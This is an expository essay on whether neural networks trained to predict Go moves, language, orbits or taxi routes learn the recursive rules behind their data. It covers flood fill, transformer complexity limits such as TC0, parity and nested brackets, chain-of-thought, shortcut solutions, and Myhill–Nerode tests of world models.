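# Why learned models of physics, language and game rules may miss the recursive rules behind their data

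## Recursive rules and the models that learn to predict them

A recursive rule defines its result by applying itself to a smaller or earlier case. Physics, language and board games all rely on such rules. A planet's position and velocity now determine its position and velocity a moment later, and the same law then applies to the new values. A sentence can contain a clause, which can contain another clause. In Go, a stone belongs to a chain if it touches a stone already in the chain. A few rules like these generate more orbits, sentences and games than anyone could list.

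Engineers now routinely train neural networks on records from such domains to predict the next word, move or planetary position. These networks are called forward-prediction models. Many predict very well, but researchers disagree about what the good ones have learned. It could be the rule, or it could be a large number of heuristics, which are partial rules that give the right answer on most training cases but not on all cases. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the history of astronomy. Kepler found geometric patterns that predicted the planets' positions. Newton later found laws that implied Kepler's patterns and also applied to problems unrelated to tracing orbits.

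### Two senses of recursion

People use the word "recursive" for two different things. One is a state update applied again and again. A system's state is information sufficient to determine what can happen next. For two bodies in orbit, Vafa and colleagues take the state to be their relative positions, relative velocities and masses. The update has the form s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t)), where s(t) is the state at time t and a(t) is the action someone takes at that time. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) defines the dynamics of a world in the same way. F is the same at every step, and the state it outputs becomes an input to the next step.

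A local F can have distant effects if it runs for long enough. *A Dynamical Systems Approach for Static Evaluation in Go* (2011) compares waves in physics, which cross long distances although their equations are local, with the ladder in Go. In a ladder, the defender extends a threatened chain, the attacker closes in again, and the pattern repeats diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge or a stone that changes the outcome. Judging a long ladder at a glance is much harder than playing out the moves.

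In the other sense, a recursive rule defines a concept in terms of itself and need not describe anything that happens over time. "The rat that the cat that the dog chased bit escaped" is an English sentence because a noun phrase may contain a clause, and that clause may contain another noun phrase built the same way. To check whether something fits such a definition, one has to apply the definition again to its parts.

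The two can differ in how much memory they need. Abelson and Sussman's programming textbook, which Source Academy publishes online, calls a process iterative if a fixed number of variables and a fixed update rule describe it completely, and recursive if it builds up a record of unfinished work. The factorial of 6 can be computed either way. Computing it as 6 times the factorial of 5 leaves a multiplication unfinished at every level, while keeping a running product and a counter takes the same few variables for any number. The sentence about the rat is harder to process iteratively, because a reader has to remember three nouns before reaching the first verb.

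### Finding a chain by flood fill

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19×19. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026) gives the relevant rules. Two points are adjacent if they lie one step apart horizontally or vertically. The empty points adjacent to a stone are its liberties. Adjacent stones of one colour form a chain and share their liberties, and a chain with no liberties left is captured and removed from the board. A lone stone on an empty board has four liberties in the middle, three on the side and two in the corner, according to the American Go Association's short rules. Players also talk about groups, which are stones that belong together without necessarily touching, but capture applies to chains.

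On the small board below, X is Black, O is White, and it is White's turn.

```
    a b c d e
5   X X . . .
4   . . O O .
3   . O X X X
2   O O X O O
1   X X X O .
```

Flood fill, the procedure behind the paint-bucket tool in drawing programs, can determine whether the black stone at a1 has a liberty. It marks a1 and checks the neighbouring points. The stone at a2 is white and the one at b1 is black, so it marks b1. Of b1's other neighbours, b2 is white and c1 is black, so it marks c1. Continuing in the same way, it marks c2, c3, d3 and e3. The neighbours of e3 include one empty point, e4, and no unmarked black stone, so the procedure stops. The chain has seven stones and a single liberty, seven steps from a1. If White plays at e4, White captures all seven stones.

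The marks keep the procedure from counting a stone twice or looping forever when a chain bends back on itself. Otherwise, the procedure repeats one instruction until nothing changes, which turns a self-referring definition into a state update. Rule-writers can also avoid recursion in the wording. Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* defines capture through paths. A stone stays if some path of adjacent stones of its colour leads to an empty point. Taylor remarks that the New Zealand rules, from which their version descends, give the definitions recursively. Both wordings result in the same captures because the path can be any length.

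A program without flood fill could instead use a list of local patterns covering the 24 points within three steps of each stone. The answer is "stays" if the stone, or a stone of its colour joined to it within two steps, touches an empty point, and "comes off" otherwise. For chains of one, two or three stones and for 2×2 squares, the list always gives the same answer as flood fill, because no two stones in those shapes are more than two steps apart. It also gives the same answer for most longer chains, which in ordinary play tend to have empty points all along them. On this board it is right about four of the five chains.

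The list fails on the long black chain. It labels a1, b1, c1 and c2 "comes off" and c3, d3 and e3 "stays", but the stones in a chain must all come off or stay together. Widening the patterns to seven steps would fix the list for this board, but it would still fail on a longer chain on a bigger board.

### How the models work

To train a forward-prediction model, engineers start with a network whose weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, are random. They feed in a sequence up to some point, and the network outputs a probability for each possible next item. The loss, a measure of error, is high when the network gave the actual next item a low probability. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it, and repeats this over very many examples. When the output is a position instead of a word, the loss can be the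 distance from the true position. The procedure contains no reference to chains, clauses or gravity. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Martin Ford, in the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, that training adjusts the connections to fit the examples and that, "if you're lucky", the network will also make correct predictions on new images.

A network's depth is the number of layers it applies one after another in a single pass. Convolutional networks suit grids such as images and Go boards, and *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) used one to play Go when human experts still beat the best programs. Each convolutional layer recomputes the numbers stored at every point from the numbers at that point and its close neighbours, often a 3×3 square, using the same weights everywhere on the board. After one such layer, a point's numbers can reflect its immediate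 neighbours, and after two, the neighbours of those.

A transformer, the design behind current language models, works on a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or moves. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In each layer, an attention step scores every token against itself and the tokens before it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses these weights to mix information from those tokens. Information can therefore cross the whole sequence in a single layer. A small network then transforms each vector separately.

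Researchers use probes to study a layer's activations, which are the numbers it produces. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given quantity, such as the colour of one point on the board, from the activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information but not that the network uses it, so careful studies also intervene by changing the activation and watching the output. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) cites a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters held that neuron at zero and positive text when they held it at one.

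### What low prediction error leaves open

If a heuristic and the true rule give different answers on some share of the training data, a model that has learned the heuristic perfectly will be wrong on the same share of new data from the same source. If walled-in chains like the one above turned up once in a million positions, the pattern list would be right 99.9999 percent of the time, and a test on a few thousand ordinary games would almost certainly not distinguish it from flood fill. Low prediction error on familiar data therefore does not show whether a model learned the rule, since a model with the rule would score just as well. In an extreme case from Li and colleagues, a program could predict every board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the move sequence in a table, and it would be odd to credit the table with a model of the game. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026)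 makes the general distinction that a predictor specifies what is likely to happen next, while a causal model specifies the mechanisms, so that one can work out what would follow from an intervention.

The problem persists in stronger systems. Jay (2026), in the Chinese tech-press article *清华姚期智团队新作*, describes work from Tsinghua University on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that come without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 99.9 percent on it and writes down detailed rules for each game as it plays. Jay compares those rules to the notebooks of Tycho Brahe, whose observations Kepler used, rather than to Kepler's laws. The researchers altered one level that needs at least 19 steps so that it allowed only 18. Astra correctly concluded that 18 was too few, but put the minimum at 22. In 12 such trials, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 together recognised the impossible level five times, and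 gave a wrong minimum in four of those. The comparison with Tycho may be too harsh, because a player could have every rule right and still get the minimum wrong if its search for the shortest solution failed.

Average accuracy can't show that a model has the concept, so researchers look for four other kinds of evidence. The most direct is performance on larger or deeper cases. Bläser and Czerner point out that Go's rules carry over unchanged to other board sizes, and *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* adds that the game works on any finite graph, that is, any finite set of points with a record of which ones are neighbours. A model that has the chain rule should therefore handle out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike its training data, such as boards of unfamiliar shape and chains longer than any it was trained on. Failure on these inputs is harder to interpret than success, because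 a model might have the right rule for one step but too few layers to apply it forty times.

A concept should also carry over to new tasks. Someone who knows what a chain is can say which chain on the board is the largest, even if nobody has asked them before. Vafa and colleagues measure this by training a model further on a small set of examples from a new task whose answers depend only on the state, then examining its answers on other inputs. The model should give the same answer for inputs that lead to the same state, and usually different answers for inputs that lead to different states. This test reveals the model's inductive bias, the kind of rule it tends to settle on when several rules fit the data. Their orbit model predicted trajectories accurately but did badly when the new task was to give the force on a planet.

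A model that has learned the rule may still make errors, but they should not cluster on one unusual kind of case. This matters a lot in Go because changing one or two stones can reverse the result, as *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) observes. A weakness that doesn't show in average results can lose games once an opponent steers towards it. Scientific American reports that KataGo, a program stronger than the best humans, regularly lost to bots that human amateurs could beat, and the best-known of these exploits uses groups of stones that form a loop.

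The remaining place to look is inside the network, for a representation of the concept that the network uses for its outputs.

### A definition of a world model

A world model is an internal representation of a domain's state, and of how it changes, that a model uses to produce its outputs, but usage of the term varies a lot. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how realistic its images look, and a reinforcement-learning researcher by whether it improves performance on a task. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), describes it as whatever lets an agent predict the consequences of its own actions.

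Li and colleagues offer a definition that experimenters can check. Take a network that receives a list of Go moves and predicts the next one. The world W is the game, including the board. An observation function α turns W into the input X, here the move list. The first part of the network, f₁, maps X to activations Z, and the second part, f₂, maps Z to the output Y. The activations contain a world model M, for instance the colour of every point, if a simple function g reads M from Z and gives the same result as computing M directly from the world by some simple function φ₁:

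φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

The function g has to be simple because an unrestricted g could do the computation itself, and its success would then reveal little about the network. A common choice is to allow only linear functions, which makes g a linear probe.

Further conditions rule out trivial cases. The world model is learned only if no equally simple function computes M directly from the input. It is emergent only if no simple function computes M from the output, since otherwise the task would require the network to compute M. It is causal if M determines some varying aspect of the output, as the neuron in the review network determined the tone of the text.

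Many Go networks receive the board as input, so finding the board in their activations with a probe does not show that they learned to represent it. For these networks, a better choice of M is the number of liberties of each stone's chain, which is not a linear function of the board.

The definition covers only the state, and Li and colleagues leave the effect of actions to future work. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) also requires the internal state to evolve in a way that predicts what comes next and to reflect the consequences of an agent's actions. A network could therefore meet the narrower definition by representing the current board, even if it had no general rule for updating it. Li and colleagues also allow the equations to hold only approximately, so a network can qualify while mixing a representation of the state with heuristics. They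 think many networks may be such mixtures, and cite one trained on the board game Othello that represents the board but still relies on brittle heuristics for its predictions.

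## What a network of fixed depth can compute in one pass

A network may rely on heuristics because it has too few layers to carry out the recursive rule. Flood fill repeats one step until it has covered the whole chain, but a twelve-layer network performs twelve rounds of computation on every board, however long the chains are. How much this matters depends on what one layer can do, which differs greatly between convolutional networks and transformers.

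### Distance and path length on a Go board

Each 3×3 convolutional layer reads only a point and its immediate neighbours, so the numbers at a point after L layers depend only on the square of side 2L + 1 around it. Opposite corners of a 19×19 board are 18 steps apart if a diagonal step counts as one. The numbers at one corner therefore can't reflect a stone in the other before layer 18, unless the network has a component that combines information from the whole board.

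Chains add a difficulty because they can bend. On the 5×5 board in the previous section, information can travel from the empty point e4 to a1 in four steps, but the path along the chain takes seven. The numbers at a1 can therefore depend on e4 after four layers, but a network that flood-filled one stone per layer would need seven to determine at a1 that the chain has a liberty.

The difference can be much larger on a full-sized board. Suppose black stones fill every second row, and a single stone joins each row to the next, alternating between the right and left ends. This chain has 199 stones, and its two ends are 198 steps apart along the chain. The chain rule covers this position, though no sensible game would produce it. An 18-layer network could have information from the whole board at every point, but it would have too few layers to follow the chain stone by stone, so it would need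 a faster way to work out which stones are connected. For transformers, the number of steps is the only difficulty, because distance doesn't limit attention.

### Parity and nested brackets

Theorists study these limits with formal languages, each a set of strings defined by an exact rule. A network recognises a language if it accepts every string in the set and rejects all others.

One example is parity, the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s. Its recursive rule is short. Adding a 0 to a string leaves the answer unchanged, and adding a 1 reverses it. Hahn (2019) points out in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that nested negations pose the same problem, because the truth of "not not not P" depends on whether the number of "nots" is odd or even.

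The other example is the Dyck languages, whose strings are correctly nested brackets, such as "([ ]( ))" but not "([)]". A string is well nested if it is empty, if it is a well-nested string inside a matching pair, or if it is two well-nested strings side by side. Linguists care about these languages because they isolate embedding. Chomsky and Schützenberger proved that two simple operations can turn Dyck languages into any context-free language, which is one whose grammar expands a symbol such as "clause" by the same rules wherever it occurs.

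Hahn proved that transformers with hard attention can recognise neither parity nor correctly nested brackets, whatever their weights. Each transformer layer runs several attention steps, called heads, in parallel, and under hard attention each head reads only the position with the highest score. The proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that they attract the heads in the first layer, then repeats this for each later layer. The output then depends on at most c of the remaining symbols, where c does not grow with the length of the input. In a long enough input, at least one unfixed symbol therefore has no effect on the output, even though changing it changes the parity. For brackets, Hahn makes the first fifth of the string opening brackets and the last fifth closing ones. The middle can still be correctly or incorrectly nested, but the output depends on too few of its symbols to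 distinguish the two cases.

The same kind of network can recognise strings made up only of 1s, because one attention head can search for a 0. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to languages in which fixing a small share of the symbols can't settle the answer, and here a single 0 settles it.

Real transformers use soft attention, which mixes information from many positions. The 2026 paper *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* examines how much difference this makes. Soft attention can count the 1s in a string. If a head gives equal weight to all n symbols, its output is the share of 1s, and multiplying by n gives their number. A later step can then map even numbers to one answer and odd numbers to the other. Counting also works for brackets of a single type, which balance if closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point and the totals match at the end.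 Counting is not enough for two types, because the round and square brackets in "([)]" each balance but cross each other.

### A fixed number of rounds of counting

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved a limit that also covers soft attention. They assume that the transformer has a fixed number of layers and that its numbers have about log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is enough precision to store a position in the input. Circuits in the class TC⁰ can compute anything that such a transformer can.

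A circuit is a network of simple gates without loops. TC⁰ circuits use threshold gates, which output 1 if at least (or at most) k of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input length n, but the longest path from input to output must stay the same length. TC⁰ contains the problems that a fixed number of rounds of counting can solve, where each round can include many counts.

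The circuit computes in three rounds whether the number of 1s in its input is even or odd, which is called parity. It first checks, for every k, whether at least k inputs are 1 and whether at most k are. It then combines each pair of results to determine whether exactly k inputs are 1. Finally, it checks whether this is true for any even k. The number of gates grows with the number of inputs, but the number of rounds stays at three.

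Transformers fit into TC⁰ because each operation in a layer does. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, describe the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for every part of a layer, using threshold gates for the averages in attention, and then connects the circuits of successive layers. With a fixed number of layers, the combined circuit has a fixed number of rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to parallelism. Engineers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because they process all positions at once, and any equally parallel design would probably have a similar limit.

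Two problems that matter for recursive rules probably lie outside TC⁰. The first is connectivity, which means deciding whether a path joins two points, given a set of points and the links between them. Deciding whether two stones in Go belong to the same chain is a case of connectivity, but it may be easier than the general problem, which allows any pattern of links and not only a grid.

The second is keeping track of a changing state. For example, the state could be the order of five cups in a row, which changes with each instruction in a list. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studies which updates a shallow transformer can reproduce in finite automata, machines with a fixed number of possible states. The answer depends on the algebra of the updates. A constant number of layers is enough for the "solvable" cases, which include rearranging three or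 four cups. Rearranging five cups is not solvable in this sense, and a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can't track their order through arbitrarily long lists unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class of circuits with two-input gates whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

### The conjectures behind the limits

The limits on connectivity and on the five cups therefore depend on separations between complexity classes that were still unproved in August 2026. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted that month that nobody had even proved that TC⁰ differs from P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. A proof that TC⁰ differs from NC¹ would have settled this too, because NC¹ lies inside P.

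AI models proved several major results in complexity theory in autumn 2026. Aaronson (2026) lists some of them in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a blog post of 25 November, but the list doesn't include a separation of TC⁰ from NC¹. OpenAI and Anthropic both proved VP ≠ VNP, meaning that some easily defined polynomials take too many additions and multiplications to compute efficiently. This result is about arithmetic and doesn't by itself separate TC⁰ from NC¹. It doesn't by itself settle P versus NP either, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* explains.

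An OpenAI proof published on 24 November is closer in subject. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, it shows that checking a list for duplicates takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates for some positive a, the first lower bound for general Boolean circuits that grows faster than the input. Separating TC⁰ from NC¹ would require showing that some problem in NC¹ can't be solved at constant depth with any polynomial number of gates. Checking for duplicates isn't such a problem, because a shallow circuit can compare all pairs at once.

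Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, but such expectations can be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, proposed in 1999, held that every algorithm for a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, as *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports. Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only on problems with more than 10^10000 variables. A result about arbitrarily large inputs can therefore be true without applying to any input that will ever exist.

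### Adding layers as inputs grow

The TC⁰ bound has the same weakness. It holds for a fixed number of layers and inputs of every length, while real networks have dozens of layers and a maximum input length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how many layers particular input lengths require and found that the number grows only with the logarithm of the length.

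To work out which points are connected, they use path doubling. The first table records which pairs of points are neighbours. The second table joins two points if they are joined in the first table or are both joined there to some third point, so it covers all paths of up to two steps. Each further round doubles the length covered, to four steps, then eight, and so on. The winding Go chain, which has 198 steps, takes eight rounds.

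Their transformer needs two layers per round and 18 others. A 19×19 board has 361 points and takes at most nine rounds, so 36 layers could answer every connectivity question on it without error. The construction also requires n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, or about 47 million for a Go board. A large enough network could in principle contain a lookup table instead, but the table would be far larger, because there are roughly 10^172 ways of filling the board with black stones, white stones and empty points. Theorems about growing inputs do not rule out a correct network for a board of fixed size.

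Tracking the cups works in a similar way. Two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to a single rearrangement, so a network can combine instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and process 1,024 instructions in ten rounds. Liu and colleagues proved that depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for every finite automaton, but the weights in their construction depended on that length. Merrill and Sabharwal found one set of weights that works at every length, provided the network repeats a block of layers more times on longer inputs.

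If each layer has its own weights, the automaton takes 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for n instructions, with the logarithm rounded up. So 32 layers are enough for 64 instructions, and 80 layers for about 262,000. The paper gives 107 and 440,000 because it leaves out the rounding. For connectivity, 32 layers are enough for 128 points, and 80 layers for 2.1 billion.

To test whether training finds such solutions, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, up to 1,024 instructions long. They measured how far into a sequence each network stayed at least 95 percent accurate, and kept the best run for each size. Doubling that length required about 4.8 more layers. The fitted line gives about 55 instructions for 12 layers and about 310 for 24. Adding width helped far less. Doubling a six-layer network's width from 512 to 1,024 raised the length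 from about 23 instructions to about 30. This agrees with the theory, in which a network of fixed depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially.

Under another conjecture, even logarithmic depth isn't enough for the hardest problems in P, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit or deciding whether a context-free grammar can generate a given string when the grammar is part of the input.

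### Nesting to a limited number of levels

Hahn's result on brackets concerns unlimited nesting, which human speakers don't produce. A reader only has to remember which brackets are currently open, and if brackets nest at most m levels deep, there are never more than m of them. With two types of bracket and three levels, for example, the list of open brackets has at most three entries, each with two possible values. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state by the same function at every step. Hewitt and colleagues, in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020), proved that such a network needs memory only proportional to m log k for k types of bracket, and that no network can manage with less.

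Transformers can do this as well. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) gives two constructions that recognise and generate such strings. The sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog has only three nested subjects, so a transformer could process sentences like it correctly without the rule for unlimited nesting. A later section covers what language models do with nested sentences in practice.

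### Writing down intermediate results

A transformer can also make several passes by writing intermediate tokens before its answer. Each token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the network can use the tokens to record the state. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved how much this adds to what a transformer can compute for an input of length n.

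Writing about log n tokens adds very little to what a transformer can compute, and a later result shows that the transformer stays within TC⁰. With a number of tokens proportional to n, it can recognise every regular language, meaning any language that a finite automaton can recognise. In the cups example, the network can write down the new order after each instruction, so it needs only one update per pass. With a polynomial number of tokens, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P.

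The proof shows how a transformer can simulate a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, which moves back and forth along a tape and changes one symbol at a time. The tape may be too long to fit into the activations, so the transformer writes a token for every move. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up what the machine wrote. The construction assumes idealised attention and a slightly modified way of normalising activations.

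Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that transformers can solve more problems when the number of written steps rises from r(n) to r(n)^(1+ε), for any ε above zero and any reasonable r(n) of at least n. For instance, they can solve more problems with n^1.01 steps than with n. The proof builds on the time hierarchy theorem, a result from the 1960s that computers can solve more problems when they have more time, so it doesn't depend on an unproved separation between complexity classes.

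### Shortcuts

A transformer that answers in a single pass can get the same results as a step-by-step process. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it reproduces T state updates with far fewer than T layers. The table shows two ways to track the parity of the string 101101.

| Symbol read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step: reverse the answer at each 1 | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |
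| Shortcut: number of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Shortcut: odd or even? | odd | odd | even | odd | odd | even |

The second row has to be filled in from left to right. The third row can be filled in any order, because attention can add up the 1s before every position at the same time. Applying the same small function to every entry then gives the last row, and one transformer layer is enough for all of this.

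Many other processes have shortcuts. The solvable automata break down into counters that wrap around, like parity, and memory cells that an input can overwrite. A single layer can simulate either component. Two layers are enough to track a token that moves left and right along a row of squares with a wall at each end, because the network can find the last time the token touched a wall and count from there. In transformers trained on this task, Liu and colleagues found attention heads that located these wall contacts.

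In one experiment, small transformers were trained on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 symbols with the correct state given at every position. For every automaton, including the one that tracks rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 percent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The networks can't have memorised the answers, because they were trained on at most a million of the at least 2^100 possible sequences.

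The parity networks nevertheless failed when the researchers changed the mix of symbols. In training, each symbol was a 1 with probability one half. Fewer than one such sequence in a million contains 75 or more 1s, so the networks had almost no chance to learn whether 75 is odd or even. Accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half, and also on sequences longer than those in training. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, made no errors on the same tests. They only have to learn that each 1 switches the count so far from even to odd or from odd to even, and every training sequence contains many examples of that.

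A shortcut can be correct. Counting the 1s in a bit string and checking whether the total is even, for example, always gives the right parity. But a network that can tell odd from even only for totals it saw in training has learned a heuristic, which may fail on other totals.

### What training finds

A transformer can express parity, but training one to compute it on long inputs usually fails. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin attribute this to parity's high sensitivity, the number of symbols in an input that would each reverse the answer if changed alone. Changing any symbol reverses parity, whereas changing one symbol can reverse a majority vote only when the vote is close.

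When an attention head averages over n symbols, changing one symbol moves the average by only 1/n. For a function such as parity, where that change flips the answer, the rest of the network has to amplify this small difference, so small changes to the weights cause large errors. Hahn and Rofin proved that transformers that fit highly sensitive functions must be at very steep minima of the loss, and found that for parity the minima get steeper as inputs get longer. Training that adjusts weights in small steps tends to miss these minima. Writing out intermediate steps makes the minima much less steep, according to *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), so it can help even with problems that a network can compute in a single pass.

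*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a transformer with random weights, as at the start of training, almost surely computes a function with at least some inputs of low sensitivity. Parity has no such inputs. The weights that produce functions without them fill a vanishingly small part of the space of all possible weights, so training is very unlikely to start there.

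Liu and colleagues did succeed with parity at 100 symbols, but their networks received the correct answer after every symbol, which makes the problem easier, and training was so unstable that the researchers reported the best of 20 runs. When they withheld many of the intermediate answers in the five-object task, transformers often failed to learn it, while LSTMs still learned it.

*Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) tested directly whether networks extend a rule to longer inputs. The study trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, grouped by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the kind of memory a machine needs to recognise them. Transformers and simple recurrent networks failed to generalise on the tasks above the regular level. LSTMs also managed tasks that require a counter. Only networks with an added stack or tape generalised on context-free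 and context-sensitive tasks. Some of the other networks fitted their training data perfectly but still failed on unfamiliar inputs, however much data and training time they got.

The Chomsky hierarchy has since proved a poor guide to what transformers can compute. Kolaitis and Sengupta argue that it suits machines that move from one state to the next, whereas a transformer works on all positions in parallel. Parity is at the lowest level of the hierarchy and balanced brackets of one type are at a higher level, but a transformer can check the brackets just by comparing counts.

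Researchers have therefore begun to ask whether a task has a program in C-RASP, a small programming language for counting the earlier positions that meet some condition and comparing the totals. Checking that brackets of one type are balanced, for example, can be done in C-RASP. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that if a task has a C-RASP program, an idealised learner trained on increasingly long inputs will settle on a single algorithm that works at every length. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports supporting experiments, in which transformers were trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for languages with a C-RASP program and fell steadily with length for the others.

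*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account so far, but the general theory gives no figure for how long the training strings must be or how many a learner needs. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a length for one restricted family of programs. That length grows as a power of the largest number in the program, and the exponent rises with the number of attention heads. Real training may also behave differently from the idealised learner. If connectivity lies outside TC⁰, no transformer of fixed depth can solve it at every length, so no guarantee of this kind can cover it. A transformer trained on short paths would then fail on some longer ones, however good the training.

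## Why accurate prediction leaves the rule undetermined: street maps and Othello boards

Even a network with enough layers to compute a rule may not learn it, because predicting the training data may not require the rule. Different states often allow the same next moves, so a model can predict legal moves without telling those states apart.

### States that look alike for one move

Suppose a lift serves floors 0 to 3. It starts on floor 0 and moves up (U) or down (D) one floor at a time. The lift is a finite automaton with four states, and a sequence of moves is valid if it never takes the lift above floor 3 or below floor 0.

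| Moves so far | Floor | Valid next moves | Can the lift go up twice more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 1 | U, D | yes |
| UU | 2 | U, D | no |
| UUDU | 2 | U, D | no |
| UUU | 3 | D | no |

Floors 1 and 2 both allow U and D. They differ only two moves ahead, because the lift can go up twice from floor 1 but not from floor 2. Checking a model's next move therefore can't reveal whether the model distinguishes the two floors.

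The problem gets worse in a taller building. With 1,000 floors, all but the top and bottom allow both moves, so a program that always answers "up or down" is right on 99.8 percent of floors, although it ignores the moves so far. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example based on Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of states.

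Perfect prediction would close this gap. The same paper proves that a model whose next-move predictions are right after every possible sequence generates all the valid sequences and no others, because a sequence is valid if and only if each move is valid when it is made. The program in the tall building is wrong on only two floors, but those are the only floors where the lift's position affects which moves are valid.

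### Two checks from the Myhill–Nerode theorem

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the late 1950s, gives a precise criterion for when two sequences lead to the same state. Two sequences are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. For the lift, UU and UUDU are equivalent, but U and UU are not, because going up twice more is valid only after U. By the theorem, a finite automaton can recognise a language if and only if sequences fall into a finite number of these equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. In this automaton, all sequences that lead to the same state therefore have the same valid continuations, and for any two different states, at least one continuation is valid from one but not the other.

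A model can violate this in two ways, and Vafa, Chen and colleagues designed a check for each. Sequence compression tests whether the model treats two histories alike if they lead to the same state. The researchers have the model continue one history and check whether it also accepts those continuations after the other.

Sequence distinction tests whether the model separates histories that lead to different states. The test uses continuations that are valid from one state but fail from the other, and only at the last move. For floors 1 and 2, UU and DUUU are two such continuations. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model accepts after one history and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the model's own separating continuations that actually separate the states.

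A model can pass one check and fail the other. The program that always outputs "up or down" has perfect compression, because it accepts everything after every history, but its distinction recall is zero. A program using the heuristic that two ups in a row lead to the top floor would fail the compression check. It would reject a further U after UU but accept one after UUDU, although the lift is on floor 2 both times.

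A neural network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so the researchers also need a cut-off. In their main results, they count a move as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1 percent.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues applied both checks to transformers trained on routes through Manhattan. They generated these routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence gives the origin, the destination and a list of compass directions. The true world model is the street network, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and the state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination.

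The first of three training sets had 2.9 million shortest routes. The second had 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks. The largest transformers had 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, 10% detours | Valid routes, 75% detours |
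|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% | 74% |

By the usual measures, all three models did very well. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection from the activations more than 90 percent of the time. The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 percent of new pairs of points.

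The detour test replaced some of a model's turns with other legal turns and let the model continue from there. When 1 percent of turns were replaced, the share of the shortest-route model's routes that were valid fell from 99 percent to 69 percent. That model's training data contained no wrong turns, whereas a random walk constantly leaves the shortest route and still has to reach the destination.

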